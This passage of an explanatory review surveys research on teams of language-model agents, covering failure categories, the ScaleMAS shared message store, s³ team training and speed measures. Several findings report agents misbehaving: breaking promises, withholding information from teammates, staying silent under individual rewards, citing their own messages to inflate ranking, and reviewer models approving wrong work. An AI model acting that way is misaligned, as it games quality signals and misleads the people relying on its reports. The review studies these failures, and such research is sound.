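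Milder conflicts of interest also cause problems. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users either one shared agent or an agent each, for jobs such as dividing a budget or placing a group food order. Groups did worse with separate agents in all four environments. A designated leader and clear priorities helped with the budget. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with the food orders.

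Agents can coordinate well in narrower settings. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) tested them on cooperative games. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, an agent playing with a copy of itself scored up to 21.9 points out of 25, compared with 17.5 for earlier systems based on language models. Only the most capable models did well with unfamiliar partners. These games have fixed rules and few possible moves, so they leave less room for misunderstanding than programming together does.

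### Fourteen kinds of failure

Many of these problems appear in an earlier list from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied seven team systems with the help of six expert annotators and sorted the systems' failures into 14 categories. Five concern the system's design and how agents follow instructions, such as repeating steps or losing the conversation history. Six concern misalignment between agents, such as withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, or an agent acting against its own reasoning. The last three are stopping too early, not checking the result, and checking it wrongly.

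Some categories of failure depend on how developers build a team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep separate histories. It found no equivalent of lost history, restarted conversations or repeated steps, because in the older systems these came from agents sharing one process. The difference comes from the design, so it isn't evidence that models have improved.

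The failures between agents have lasted longer. CooperBench's agents ignored their partners and broke promises, and most of Anthropic's groups failed to use private facts. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents making forecasts together, where pressure to agree overrode a correct minority view. In another case, later agents based a confident forecast on weak evidence from earlier agents without checking it.

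Agents also continue to make checking errors. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the categories to agents conducting investigations. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash approved faulty output in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With Kimi K2, the figures were 83% and 43%. This error separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other category.

### Repeated work and human review

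A misunderstanding between agents wastes more than the tokens in the messages that caused it. Suppose two agents split a four-hour job evenly. After half an hour, one changes an interface, and the other keeps building on the old version. The merge fails at the two-hour mark. A person takes half an hour to find out why, and the second agent then redoes an hour and a half of work, so the job takes four hours, as long as one agent would have needed.

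If both agents worked twice as fast, the job would take two and a quarter hours, because the person would still need half an hour for review. One agent at that speed would finish in two hours. As agents get faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time.

Half an hour may be an underestimate. The records Cemri and colleagues studied averaged more than 15,000 lines, and at two seconds a line, reading one would take over eight hours. There may be no obvious place to start, since *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without any error message.

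Experts also disagree about where a run went wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators marked the steps that caused failures. Of the steps they marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by just one. The annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) agreed more often, with first-round scores of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the decisive step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They needed further rounds of discussion to settle their remaining disagreements.

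Having another model do the review does not yet solve this. *MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for hidden failures in team records. Two people audited 45 of the records and found 21 more failures, only five of which were found by both.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested models as reviewers of coding agents' work. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the wrong solutions and rejected 8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40% of the wrong solutions but rejected 58% of the correct ones, so it was hardly better than guessing. A reviewer this strict creates more work, because agents have to redo correct solutions or a person has to overrule it.

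## ScaleMAS: coordination through a searchable store of messages

The pairs of agents in CooperBench often failed because one had the wrong idea of what the other was doing. Sending every message to every agent might fix that, but the amount to read grows quickly with the size of the team. If each of N agents sends one message to all the others, there are N(N − 1) deliveries, which is 90 for ten agents, 9,900 for a hundred and 999,000 for a thousand. At 250 tokens per message, each member of the thousand-agent team would have to read about 250,000 tokens in a single round, nearly enough to fill Kimi K2.5's context window.

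In October 2026, researchers at Meta and Harvard published ScaleMAS, a system in which agents write their results to a shared store instead of messaging each other. Agents search the store when they need something, and each search returns at most eight messages.

### Brooks's law and teams of agents

Human programmers have a similar problem. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take up their colleagues' time while they learn the project, and the number of pairs who may need to talk, n(n − 1)/2, grows roughly with the square of the team. (The number of deliveries is twice as large because each pair can send messages in both directions.)

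Wu, Liang and Hu looked for a similar effect in agents in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, published in November 2026. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, and kept the model, prompts and roles the same. As the teams grew, the number of tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents for seven of the applications, and six for the other, and then rose. The total number of tokens rose throughout.

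Wu and colleagues call the lowest point the optimal team size, but it is a poor guide to how many agents to use. Tokens per agent can fall simply because more agents share the same job. Suppose the job itself takes W tokens and coordination adds a·n² tokens for a team of n. Then

tokens per agent = W/n + a·n

which is lowest when n = √(W/a). At that point a·n² equals W, so the team spends as many tokens on coordination as on the job. If the lowest point is at eight agents, a team of eight uses nearly twice as many tokens as one agent. The experiment also didn't measure how long the teams took or how good their applications were, so it can't show whether Brooks's law, which is about time, holds for agents.

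Brooks suggested organizing programmers like a surgical team, in which specialists support one person who does the central work. Wu and colleagues built a version for agents, with a coordinator that passes most information between specialists, so the number of connections grows only in proportion to the team's size. On five web applications, the team completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code as a single agent, and used about the same number of tokens. But it took 214.5 seconds on average, while Claude Code took 159.7. Without one inventory application, which caused most of the delay, the team was still 9 seconds slower.

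### Publish, search and visit

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ScaleMAS, a system that limits how much an agent reads at a time instead of which agents can communicate. It builds on the "blackboard" systems of early AI, in which separate programs wrote partial results to a shared workspace. Those programs could scan the whole workspace with little computation, but a language model has to process every token it reads.

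All agents in ScaleMAS have the same prompt and the usual tools for their task. No agent leads or assigns work. Each has three additional tools:

- Publish adds a message to the store. The message names the piece of work the agent did, gives the result and a short rationale, and lists the earlier messages or sources it used.
- Search takes a description of what the agent needs and returns up to eight messages that match.
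- Visit fetches up to eight messages by their numbers, which lets an agent follow references.

The system rejects a message if it refers to something that doesn't exist, or if its rationale doesn't explain what each reference contributed. Nobody can edit or delete a message, so a reference always leads to the text its author saw. A search result also lists the latest messages that cite it, up to eight, but never names its author.

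In one example, two agents look for a person without waiting for each other. One publishes a candidate name and later a second message that confirms one of the clues. The other finds the second message by searching, follows its reference to the first, and publishes a conclusion that cites both.

The shared part of the prompt describes the store as the agent's own record of a task that spans many sessions, and doesn't mention other agents. This may avoid some of the trouble agents have working with peers, because an agent only has to pick up unfinished work, not model what a partner is doing now.

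On two of the four tasks, a message's description and result are limited to 256 tokens combined, so a search returns up to about 2,000 tokens, plus the rationales and links. On the other two, the limit is 1,024 tokens, or about 8,000 per search. If 128 agents each broadcast one 256-token message, every agent would receive about 32,500 tokens. But the limit applies to each search, and agents can search as often as they like. On a task that involved looking for contradictions in software manuals, a lone Claude Sonnet 5 agent searched its store 12 times on average, while each agent in a group of eight searched 65 times. The amount each agent read therefore still grew with the group, because agents chose to search more often.

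### Ranking messages by citations

Limiting search results to eight messages works only if they are the right ones. ScaleMAS ranks messages by how well their words match the search and by how often later messages cite them. It uses citations much as Google's original PageRank used links between web pages.

Each message has a weight s, which starts at 0. When another message cites it, the weight moves 30% of the way toward 1:

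s ← s + 0.3·(1 − s)

Each message's weight s shrinks by 2% at every step of the run (s ← 0.98·s). A message's score for a search is its weight plus its text match, which the system scales so that the best match gets 1. A message that doesn't match the search at all can't appear, however high its weight.

Suppose a message's first citation raises its weight to 0.30. Ten steps later, the weight has shrunk to 0.30 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.245. A second citation then raises it to 0.245 + 0.3 × 0.755 ≈ 0.47. With a text match of 0.7, the message scores 1.17 and ranks above an uncited message that matches perfectly and scores 1.00. If no agent cites the first message again, its weight falls below 0.30 after another 23 steps, and the uncited message moves ahead.

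The citation weights made a difference when eight agents running Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had to name the author of a set of papers. The wrong answer, Muszyńska, and the right one, Rojowski, entered the store one step apart, but later messages cited only the Rojowski messages. Four agents that had settled on Muszyńska each changed their answer after one search. A Rojowski message ranked first in three of those four searches, whereas a Muszyńska message would have ranked first in all four without the citation weights.

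The weight measures how much agents use a message, not whether they agree with it. Agents are prompted to cite a message even when they contradict it, so a refutation raises the rank of the claim it refutes. Agents can also raise the weight of their own messages by citing them, as one did in the Rojowski case. The list of later citations helps readers spot refuted claims, because a recent refutation would usually appear there.

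Qi and colleagues found that on BrowseComp-Plus, 85% of the most-cited fifth of messages contributed to a correct answer, compared with 29% of the least-cited fifth. This comparison is partly circular, because they followed the citations to decide which messages had contributed. A better test uses the documents that the benchmark's creators marked as evidence. Other agents cited messages naming one of those documents about twice as often as messages naming other documents.

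### Results with up to 128 agents

Qi and colleagues tested ScaleMAS on four tasks. Three came from existing benchmarks: answering web research questions (BrowseComp-Plus), proving algebra theorems in Lean (FATE), and repairing software (SWE-bench Verified). They built the fourth, Contradiction Audit, by inserting 20 contradictions into the documentation of each of 16 software projects, including Docker and the Linux kernel. For example, one passage in the Docker documentation lists an installer as shrinking from 960 MB to 400 MB, and an altered passage gives 720 MB.

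They ran Qwen3.5-9B on all four tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 on all but software repair, using harder versions of the theorems and the audit for Claude. The table shows the scores for ScaleMAS with Qwen, in percent.

| Task | 1 agent | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents | 128 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 38.1 | 55.1 | 60.0 | 65.3 | – |
| FATE, easier set | 24.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 | 56.0 | just under 60 |
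| Contradiction Audit | 4.1 | 10.0 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 50.9 |

Increasing the number of agents from 16 to 128 added less than four points on the theorems but over 21 on the audit, where more agents can compare more passages. Software repair leveled off after eight agents. Separate agents leveled off there too, so the limit was probably the model's ability. With Claude, the audit score rose from 10.6% for one agent to 57.5% for eight.

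The scoring favors larger groups. On the three borrowed benchmarks, Qi and colleagues used best-of-N scoring, which counts only the group's best answer, so each extra agent adds another try and wrong answers aren't penalized. The audit doesn't penalize false reports either. In the version Qwen received, a random pair of passages would include an altered one almost a quarter of the time, which is enough to count as a find.

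The most informative comparison is with separate agents that don't communicate, because they get the same number of tries as ScaleMAS. They also did better in larger groups, but ScaleMAS beat them at every group size on all four tasks. On software repair, four ScaleMAS agents and eight separate agents both scored 80.0%, but the ScaleMAS agents used 15.3 million tokens per problem and the separate agents used 28.3 million.

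The other systems compared were AOrchestra, which has a lead agent; DeLM, in which all agents read one shared context; and a debate in which every agent reads what all the others wrote. On BrowseComp-Plus, eight ScaleMAS agents scored 60.0% and sixteen DeLM agents scored 26.0%, with each team using about 20 million tokens per question. Debate scored between 28% and 32% at every team size, although its token use grew from 5.6 million with two agents to 48.5 million with sixteen.

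Qi and colleagues blame the growing amount of text each agent has to read. But the debate's tokens per agent barely changed, from 2.8 million to 3.0 million, while the number of message deliveries per round would have grown from 2 to 240. One reason may be that the agents regularly replaced their older history with a short summary, which limits how much text they carry forward. The extra messages may have hurt mainly by distracting the agents or drawing them toward the same answer. Best-of-N scoring especially penalizes debate because agents that agree on a wrong answer lose the benefit of many tries.

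The gap was much smaller with Claude. At about 3.5 million tokens per question, eight ScaleMAS agents scored 79.8%, eight debaters 73.0% and four separate agents 72.0%. A stronger model seems to handle a crowded context better.

Larger groups also needed fewer turns per agent. On BrowseComp-Plus, the average fell from 304 turns for one Qwen agent to 205 in a group of eight, and from 150 to 94 with Claude. If every turn took the same time, the average agent would finish about a third sooner. The actual time saved is uncertain because a run ends only when its slowest agent stops, and Qi and colleagues did not report elapsed time. The lone Qwen agent was also limited to 300 actions and probably ran out on most questions, while the group of eight had 2,400 in total.

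### Notes to oneself and notes from others

Even a single agent can benefit from the store. On every task except software repair, the system cut an agent's history once it reached ten turns, keeping the last three turns and a summary of the rest. An agent that had published a finding to the store could retrieve it after the cut, while an agent without a store had only the summary of its earlier turns.

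To separate this benefit from teamwork, Qi and colleagues gave four Qwen agents either no store, a private store each, or a shared one.

| Task | No store | Private stores | Shared store |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 38.0% | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| FATE, easier set | 36.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.0% | 71.6% | 80.0% |
| Contradiction Audit | 8.1% | 6.6% | 10.0% |

On BrowseComp-Plus, private notes added 8.8 points and reading other agents' notes added another 8.3, so about half the gain did not depend on agents working together. On software repair, where agents kept their full history, private notes added only 3.6 points and sharing added 8.4. The differences on the theorems and the audit are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

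Sharing without good ranking can be worse than not sharing. When Qi and colleagues removed the citation weights and ranked messages by text match alone, the score for eight agents on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.0% to 40.8%. Four agents with private stores scored 46.8% with half as many tries. On the audit, the score fell from 23.1% to 9.7%. Showing matching messages in random order worked about as well as ranking them by text match, so nearly all the benefit of ranking came from the citations.

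The logs also show how often agents depended on each other. On BrowseComp-Plus with eight Qwen agents, 24% of the correct answers drew on an evidence document that another agent had found and the answering agent had never opened, up from 9% with two agents. In one run on the harder theorems, eight Claude agents had to prove that a certain set of polynomials lacks unique factorization. Two agents published lemmas, a third published an outline with three gaps, and a fourth read these, filled the gaps, and passed Lean's check on its third try. A single agent and a group of four had both failed to prove the theorem. Qi and colleagues chose such cases partly because a single agent had failed, so the cases illustrate how agents can build on each other's work but don't show how often this happens.

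### Missing agents and mistaken ones

Agents in ScaleMAS don't wait for one another, so a crash does little damage. When Qi and colleagues added an agent that failed at every step to seven working ones, the group scored 19.4% on the audit, the same as the seven alone. DeLM's score fell below 1% with one failing agent, perhaps because the errors disrupted the step in which it divides the task.

In another test, each agent randomly missed 80% of its steps. Eight such agents, equivalent to fewer than two working full time, proved 22.0% of the easier theorems. One agent that missed as many steps proved 2.0%, and one that never missed a step proved 24.0%. A returning agent could search the store for what it had missed. AOrchestra lost more than half its score when agents missed only 20% of their steps, because everything passes through its lead agent.

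These tests cover agents that stop working, which is the easiest failure for a shared store to handle because a stopped agent publishes nothing. An agent that publishes a plausible false result could do more harm, since others may build on it and their citations would raise its ranking. In one BrowseComp-Plus run, all four Claude agents pursued the same wrong actor until one checked a clue the others had overlooked. The Fermat teams used Lean to reject false proofs in their shared databases, but most research and office work has no such checker.

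Google previewed a swarm command in Antigravity, its coding tool, in November 2026. According to Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, named agents split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. In ScaleMAS, by contrast, messages are anonymous, nobody divides the task in advance, and citations are the only signal of quality. A verifier could catch a false result before other agents rely on it, but if all work has to pass through one, it can become a bottleneck like the integrator that Cursor removed. A message board reduces reading only if each agent reads just part of it. If all N agents read every post, the team is back to N(N − 1) readings per round.

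## s³: training agents to coordinate

The agents in ScaleMAS learned from a prompt how to use their shared store, because nobody had trained them to work as a team. Moonshot trained its Kimi models for teamwork, but only as lead agents. In November 2026, Jha, Faria and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published s³, a method that trains every member of a team and lets the agents work out how to organize themselves. Where one agent could do the task alone, *s3* compared the teams with solo agents trained on the same budget and scored as best-of-N, so a team couldn't look good just by making more attempts.

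### Identical agents with optional messages

An s³ team is N copies of one small model. The agents have no leader, roles or turns, and each works on its own copy of the task. They can use one tool to send a message to a teammate or to everyone, and another to fetch unread messages, but they don't have to use either. Agents can't see each other's reasoning or tool results, so a discovery helps the others only if its finder sends it and they read it.

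When a message arrives, the system tells the recipient who sent it but doesn't show the text. An agent that is busy writing gets this notice when its current request to the server ends. Jha and colleagues limit each request to 1,024 tokens, so at 50 tokens per second the agent would get the notice within about 20 seconds. The limit also stops one agent's long reasoning from holding up teammates that share the server. An agent can go idle, using no tokens until a message wakes it.

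The prompt helps the agents by suggesting what kinds of information are worth sharing and, in one of the two tasks, by including an example message.

### One reward for the whole team

Every member of a team receives the same reward:

R = S · ( 1 − 0.25 · min( 1, T / (N·L) ) )

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, T is the number of tokens all the agents generated, and L is each agent's token allowance. A team that succeeds using half its total allowance gets 0.875, and one that uses all of it gets 0.75. A team that fails gets 0 regardless of how many tokens it generated. If the score also penalized failing teams for the tokens they used, a struggling team would do better by giving up early.

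The reward depends on the team's best outcome, not the sum of its members' outcomes. Under a sum, sixteen agents that all found the answer would earn four times as much as four agents that did, although the answer is no more useful. An average would avoid this but reward each agent for being right itself. Jha and colleagues expect that this would lead agents to solve the problem separately and then argue toward a consensus. When the reward is based on the best outcome, an extra agent is worth having only if it makes success more likely or reduces the resources needed. The drawback, as with best-of-N scoring, is that the reward doesn't penalize wrong answers from other members.

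The Kimi Team froze its subagents because it is hard to tell which of them deserves credit for a result. s³ makes no attempt to tell. For each problem, eight separate teams make an attempt, and the training compares their rewards:

A = ( R − average of the eight rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the eight rewards )

Every token a team's members write, including their messages, gets that team's A. Training makes similar text more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of the eight teams succeed, one using 20% of its token allowance and the other 60%. Their rewards are 0.95 and 0.85, which give A values of about +1.86 and +1.60, while the six failed teams get −0.58. An agent that did nothing useful on the best team also gets +1.86, but over many problems, the effects on habits that good and bad teams share should cancel out. Once all eight teams succeed, their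 rewards differ only because of token use, so training mostly rewards using fewer tokens.

### Two tasks that respond differently to more agents

In the first task, information aggregation, each agent receives a private number from 1 to 99, and the team has to return all the numbers in ascending order. Sorting them is easy, but an agent first needs N − 1 numbers from its teammates. Each transfer succeeds only if the owner sends the number and the recipient reads it and records it correctly. If that happens with probability q, independently each time, a given agent gets the full list with probability q^(N−1). Any of the N agents could be the one that answers, so

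chance of success ≤ min( 1, N·q^(N−1) )

In the second task, decentralized exploration, agents look for the exit of a maze, and any of them can find it alone. If each separate attempt succeeds with probability p, best-of-N succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

| | 4 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Combining private numbers, q = 0.5 | at most 50% | at most 0.05% |
| Combining private numbers, q = 0.8 | no limit below 100% | at most 56% |
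| Searching separately, p = 0.2 | 59% | 97% |

For q = 0.5, the limits are 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5 and 16 × 0.5¹⁵ ≈ 0.0005. For q = 0.8, the limit for four agents is 4 × 0.8³ = 2.05, which is more than 1 and so rules nothing out. The limits are also loose, since at q = 0.8 a given agent in the team of sixteen has only a 3.5% chance of getting the full list. For a 90% chance, q would have to be 0.993, compared with 0.965 in a team of four, so transfers in the larger team can fail only about a fifth as often.

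Real transfers are not independent, because when an agent doesn't send its number, all the others miss it. Only that agent can then complete the list without guessing, and if two agents don't send theirs, none can. Separate searches are not fully independent either, since copies of one model tend to try the same paths.

### Combining private numbers

Jha and colleagues trained teams of four on this task with Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. They compared s³ with two other methods that used the same number of team attempts. One rewarded each agent only for its own correct list, and the other trained the model to imitate its successful teams. The table shows the results on new problems.

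| Training | Problems solved by four agents |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Individual rewards | 12.5% |
| Imitating successful teams | 34.9% |
| s³ | 93.2% |

With eight agents, twice as many as in training, s³ teams solved over 25 times as many problems as the strongest baseline, the imitation-trained teams. The published differences imply scores of about 55% and 2%, so the ratio is large partly because the baseline's score was so low. With twelve agents, s³ was 17.7 points ahead of both other methods, and with sixteen all three performed poorly.

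The factor of 25 compares two ways of training a team. It can't be a comparison with solo agents, because an agent that knows only its own number can't answer. A useful control would have been one agent that receives all the numbers at the start, like the fully informed agent in Anthropic's experiment with private facts. It would have shown how much having to communicate reduces the team's success.

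According to the training records, about half of the teams early on had a member that never sent its number. By the end, each agent broadcast its number exactly once in about 80% of teams. The agents also learned to send before reading, with the share that checked their messages first falling from 20% to 0.4%.

Shorter reasoning probably helped. An untrained agent typically wrote 700 to 880 words before its first action, and a teammate's message often interrupted it before it finished. About 40% of the agents whose first turn ended in an interruption never sent their own number, compared with about 12% of the others. After training, the first thought was typically 65 words long, and every agent sent its number before a message could interrupt it. The median time between a message being sent and being read fell from 17 seconds to 5. Judging by the published efficiency figures, the team's output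 fell from about a third of its token allowance to 3%, or from roughly 12,000 tokens to 1,200. The agents got faster by writing less, an improvement that tokens per second would not have measured.

Most of the remaining failures had little to do with communication. In 71% of the teams that failed in the second half of training, an agent had received every number but put a wrong one in its answer. In another 12%, the agent dropped or repeated a number or sorted the list incorrectly. A larger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

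### Why individual rewards led to silence

Sending a number helps only the sender's teammates, so an agent with an individual reward gains nothing from it. Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods game, in which everyone benefits if all contribute, but each player does better by leaving it to the others. Under individual rewards, the share of agents that read before sending rose to 48%, and many never sent a number.

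Late in this training, agents that never sent anything were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did. But teams with a silent agent succeeded about 6 percentage points less often than other teams on the same problem. The training therefore reinforced silence even though silence hurt the group. The agents do not seem to have planned this, since the silent ones mentioned rewards or credit in only 1% of their turns, and in 47% they wrote that they meant to send their number.

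### Searching a maze

The maze task used a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each maze has 391 rooms and 27 dead ends, one of which is the exit. A full search can take 780 moves, usually more than one agent can make with 8,192 tokens. Every agent starts in the same room and sees the doors listed in the same order.

Before the main training, Jha and colleagues had the model imitate scripted explorers in smaller mazes. The explorers announced which branch they were taking and which branches they had finished. Solo agents imitated similar explorers that sent no messages. Both groups then trained on the same mazes, with 512 agent attempts per update and the same allowance for each agent.

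With four agents, s³ found the exit in 89.6% of mazes and best-of-four in 80.2%. The gap depended heavily on the number of agents.

| Agents | s³ compared with best-of-N |
|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 points |
| 2 | +4.7 |
| 4 | +9.4 |
| 6 | +7.3 |
| 8 | +0.5 |
| 12 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 0.0 |

The 9.4-point gain is not statistically significant after correcting for two comparisons, but the 7.3-point gain with six agents is. In larger groups, separate agents nearly always find the exit, so messages can improve little. In practice, communication lets a smaller team do the same job, since four communicating agents nearly matched six separate ones. At any team size, though, s³ had no clear advantage in successes per token.

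Removing the messages lowered the four-agent team's success rate by 19 points, to 70.3%. The claim that s³ cuts repeated work by nearly 50% also comes from this comparison, with repeated work meaning overlap between the rooms that different agents visited. But teams without messages are a weaker baseline than best-of-four, which beat them by 10 points. Their members tended to take the first door on the list, so they often failed when the exit was behind the third. The solo-trained agents in best-of-four chose at random, which spread them almost evenly over the three doors. This difference probably explains much of the 10-point gap.

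Individual rewards worked as well as shared ones here, with a success rate of 90.6%. Jha and colleagues explain that reports from teammates help each agent find the exit. But only the first agent to reach the exit got a reward, so an agent could lose the reward by sending a helpful report. The agents may have kept reporting mainly because the scripted explorers had done so.

The demonstrations also weaken the claim that organization emerged from training. The teams kept using the script's two kinds of message throughout. Reinforcement learning raised their success rate from 84.9% to 89.6%, while the solo agents' rate fell from 81.8% to 80.2%. Teams that trained without demonstrations solved only 13.5% of the mazes, slightly fewer than solo agents trained the same way. In the maze, the script supplied the way to divide the work, and training refined it. The number task is better evidence for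 emergence, because its agents had no demonstrations beyond the example in their prompt.

Even the trained teams divided the maze imperfectly. All four agents announced a branch before reading anything, and 40% of these first announcements repeated a teammate's choice, about as many as if the four agents had picked among three doors at random. Only 14% of later announcements repeated a teammate's. False reports did more damage than repeated choices. In 32% of failed teams, an agent had read that a branch was empty when it contained the exit. Teams with such a report succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for the others. Every false report came from an agent that had not visited all the rooms of the branch.

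### Hugging Face's reproduction

*Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (kashif, mhassanch and colleagues, November 26, 2026) presents a small reproduction of the number task for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Readers can run a version of it in about five hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, for roughly $50. *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports a longer run on eight H200s. Over 75 updates, the success rate of four-agent teams rose from 6.56% to 82.34%, and the average attempt shrank from 12,827 tokens to 8,026. The trained team solved 26 of 32 new problems.

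This run seems to have stopped partway through the development that Jha and colleagues observed over 200 updates. Its teams still sent 5.73 broadcasts per attempt when four would have been enough, and only 18% of the teams had settled on one broadcast per agent. They also used about 22% of their token allowance, compared with 3% for the fully trained s³ teams.

智东西 also compares the trained team with repeated attempts by the barely trained one. Early in training, the team solved 37.5% of problems at least once in eight attempts, using about 103,000 tokens per problem. Late in training, it solved 82.3% in a single attempt, using about 8,000. But training took 19,200 team attempts at around 10,000 tokens each, or some 190 million tokens. At a saving of about 95,000 tokens per problem, the trained team would have to work on about 2,000 problems to make up for that, and more if the computation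 for updating the model is counted.

The reproduction has no single-agent control, for the same reason as the original. Hugging Face plans to compare teams with single agents at equal budgets in later posts, using tasks that one agent can complete alone. The results so far show that a small model can learn to exchange information efficiently, but they don't show that dividing the information among four agents was a good idea.

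### Larger models and other rewards

The s³ experiments used two artificial tasks, very small models and at most sixteen agents. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, so their error bars show variation between test runs, not training runs. A current frontier model could presumably sort four numbers with its teammates without special training. But most of Anthropic's groups failed to pool their private facts, which suggests that the problem is not limited to small models.

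Some stronger models benefit from communication without any team training. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents without assigned roles share a directory while working on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. A team solved as many tasks as four times as many agents working separately. The researchers caution that separate agents may do better when computation is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress.

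A single shared reward may not be the best way to train a team either. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards agents for sharing useful information as well as for the outcome. On seven unfamiliar tasks, models with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained this way scored about three points higher per task than the best alternative. The advantage could be larger in big teams, where one agent's actions have less effect on a shared reward.

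The closest large-scale relative of s³ is Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter model. Zarov, Course and colleagues (*Avalon-M1*, 2026) trained it on one collective reward, but with a lead agent that calls on up to eight specialists. On a set of advanced mathematical proofs, the full team scored 39.0% and a single agent scored 23.8%. Over a wider set of benchmarks, the single agent recovered about four fifths of the team's gain when it was allowed to think for as many tokens as the team. Jha and colleagues add that nobody trained a solo version of Avalon on the same tasks, so the remaining fifth may not come from teamwork.

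The team's advantage in time was much larger. Zarov and colleagues calculate that the team reached similar scores in about a third of the time the single agent needed with the same number of tokens. Their training had a time limit, which made parallel work worthwhile, whereas the s³ reward penalizes token use and gives no credit for finishing sooner.

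## Throughput per user tested against other measures

Throughput per user is a good guide to waiting time when the user has one stream of text, waits for that stream, and has a use for every token in it. All three conditions hold for someone reading a chatbot's answer, but at least one failed for each of the teams described so far.

| Case | Figure | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi's Agent Swarm | 32 subagents at once on one request | one stream |
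| Navier–Stokes proof | about 410,000 tokens per second for one user | one stream |
| C compiler | about 2 of 14 days spent writing | waiting on the stream |
| Zeta-function result | 12 hours before the coordinator used a key finding | waiting on the stream |
| Cursor's old SQLite swarm | over 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours | useful tokens |
| Second Fermat proof | a third as many tokens as the first | useful tokens |
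| CooperBench pairs | up to a fifth of steps spent on messages that did not raise success | useful tokens |
| s³ number task | about 90% less output after training, with far more successes | useful tokens |

Everyday work with agents also contradicts the first assumption. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day. To fit that into an eight-hour day, they would have had to run at least seven agents at a time.

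The second assumption can fail even with one agent. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 4,300 of their own Claude Code and Codex sessions and found that the agent was waiting for the person 92.3% of the time. The person was presumably away from the computer for much of that time, so the figure doesn't show that people never wait for agents.

### The case for faster streams

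While an agent on the critical path is writing, the task proceeds only as fast as that agent writes, and adding more agents can't shorten that step. An entirely serial task can finish sooner only if the agents write faster, write less or spend less time on tools.

A faster stream also needs no planner, and it speeds up coordination without adding more of it. Throughput per user is hard to inflate with useless work, since extra agents and repeated messages don't make any one stream faster.

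People do wait when they work interactively. Requests in the TraceLab sessions took 4.3 minutes on average, and generation by the model took 41.0% of request time. Doubling generation speed would save about 50 seconds per request, which matters to someone debugging a program with the agent. Anthropic recommends fast mode for this kind of work and standard speed for long autonomous tasks.

Throughput per user also lets companies that run the servers compare costs at the same speed. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* gives the example of multi-token prediction, in which a model proposes several tokens and checks them in one pass. On one Nvidia system running at 150 tokens per second per user, the technique cut the cost of a million tokens from about $2.35 to $0.11.

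A faster stream helps more when the model spends more of the total time writing. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Claude Code with open models on five benchmarks. With good caching, decode took 91.0–98.6% of the model's time. Tools took at most 28.7% of the total time, and that highest share was on a benchmark that required web searches. In *JS²* (2026), the model took 99.87% of the time on short programming exercises, where the generated code runs almost instantly, and 60–72% on web searches.

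Other measurements are less favorable to throughput per user. *SPORK* (2026) found that decoding took 57.2% of the time on BrowseComp. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents working under a time limit spent 54–73% of it running tools. The smallest of three Qwen models generated 127 tokens per second, but all three took a similar number of steps per minute.

The table applies Amdahl's law to these shares, treating the model's writing as the part that gets faster.

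| Work | Model's share of time | Speedup if the model is twice as fast | Limit, however fast the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming exercises, *JS²* | 99.87% | 2.00 | about 770 |
| HotpotQA web searches, *JS²* | 71.56% | 1.56 | 3.5 |
| BrowseComp, *SPORK* | 57.2% | 1.40 | 2.3 |
| Real coding sessions, Zhu and colleagues | 41.0% | 1.26 | 1.7 |
| Time-limited runs with Qwen-35B, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | 30% | 1.18 | 1.4 |

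The figure for real coding sessions probably understates the gain on a typical request. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of tool time, so most requests involved much less waiting for tools than the average suggests. The *JS²* figures may overstate the gain, because they count all of the model's time, including time in a queue. Throughput per user excludes queueing, which can take longer than decode on a busy server.

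### A 15-fold advantage that shrank

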